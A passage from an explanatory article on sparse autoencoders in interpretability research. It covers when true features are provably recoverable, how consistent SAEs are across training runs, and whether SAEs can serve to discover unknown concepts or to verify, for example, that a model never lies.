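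Some latents may belong to none of the three. A latent for "animals except dogs" can arise simply because it lowers the SAE's penalty, even if it is neither a natural category in the text nor a quantity the model uses.

### When recovery is possible

Recovery is provable under some conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that the true features minimise the loss if almost every input has at most one active feature, there are enough latents, and no two feature directions form an acute angle. The three directions 120 degrees apart meet these conditions as long as only one is active at a time. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per input but requires a limit on their number, nearly perpendicular directions, and at least as many data points as features. Its theorem doesn't require knowing the number of features in advance, because it identifies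 the smallest set that accounts for the data.

It is uncertain whether language models meet such conditions. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues compared had about 160 active latents per word, far more than one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn overlap little enough for the theory to apply. Even with the correct dictionary, an ordinary encoder may be too simple to identify which features are active. The paper proposes changing the model to bring it closer to the theory. But a more powerful encoder is not enough by itself. The Matching Pursuit SAEs had one and still reconstructed the activations from the wrong features.

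Better training might also make SAEs more consistent. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of 0.80 between paired latents from different runs of TopK SAEs on a language model. This average is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%, which are shares of latents above a threshold. In artificial data, more consistent SAEs also recovered the true features better, so consistency is a useful check. But it can't replace testing against known features, because in the RBM experiments described earlier, two students could resemble each other without resembling their teacher.

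Another reply is that SAEs can be useful even if their features are not unique. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the disappointing results mostly concern concepts researchers had already chosen, for which supervised methods tend to work better. Researchers can instead use an SAE to find candidate concepts that nobody had thought to look for, such as an unexpected source of bias in a model's answers. They can then label examples of the concept and test it by other means. Differences between seeds may even help, because each new SAE can provide candidates that the others lacked. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

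This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a source of hypotheses. It does not extend to the more ambitious use Paulo and Belrose describe, of listing all of a model's features to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. A search through one dictionary could miss the relevant feature because that training run did not produce a latent for it, or because a more specific latent had absorbed it in the cases that matter.
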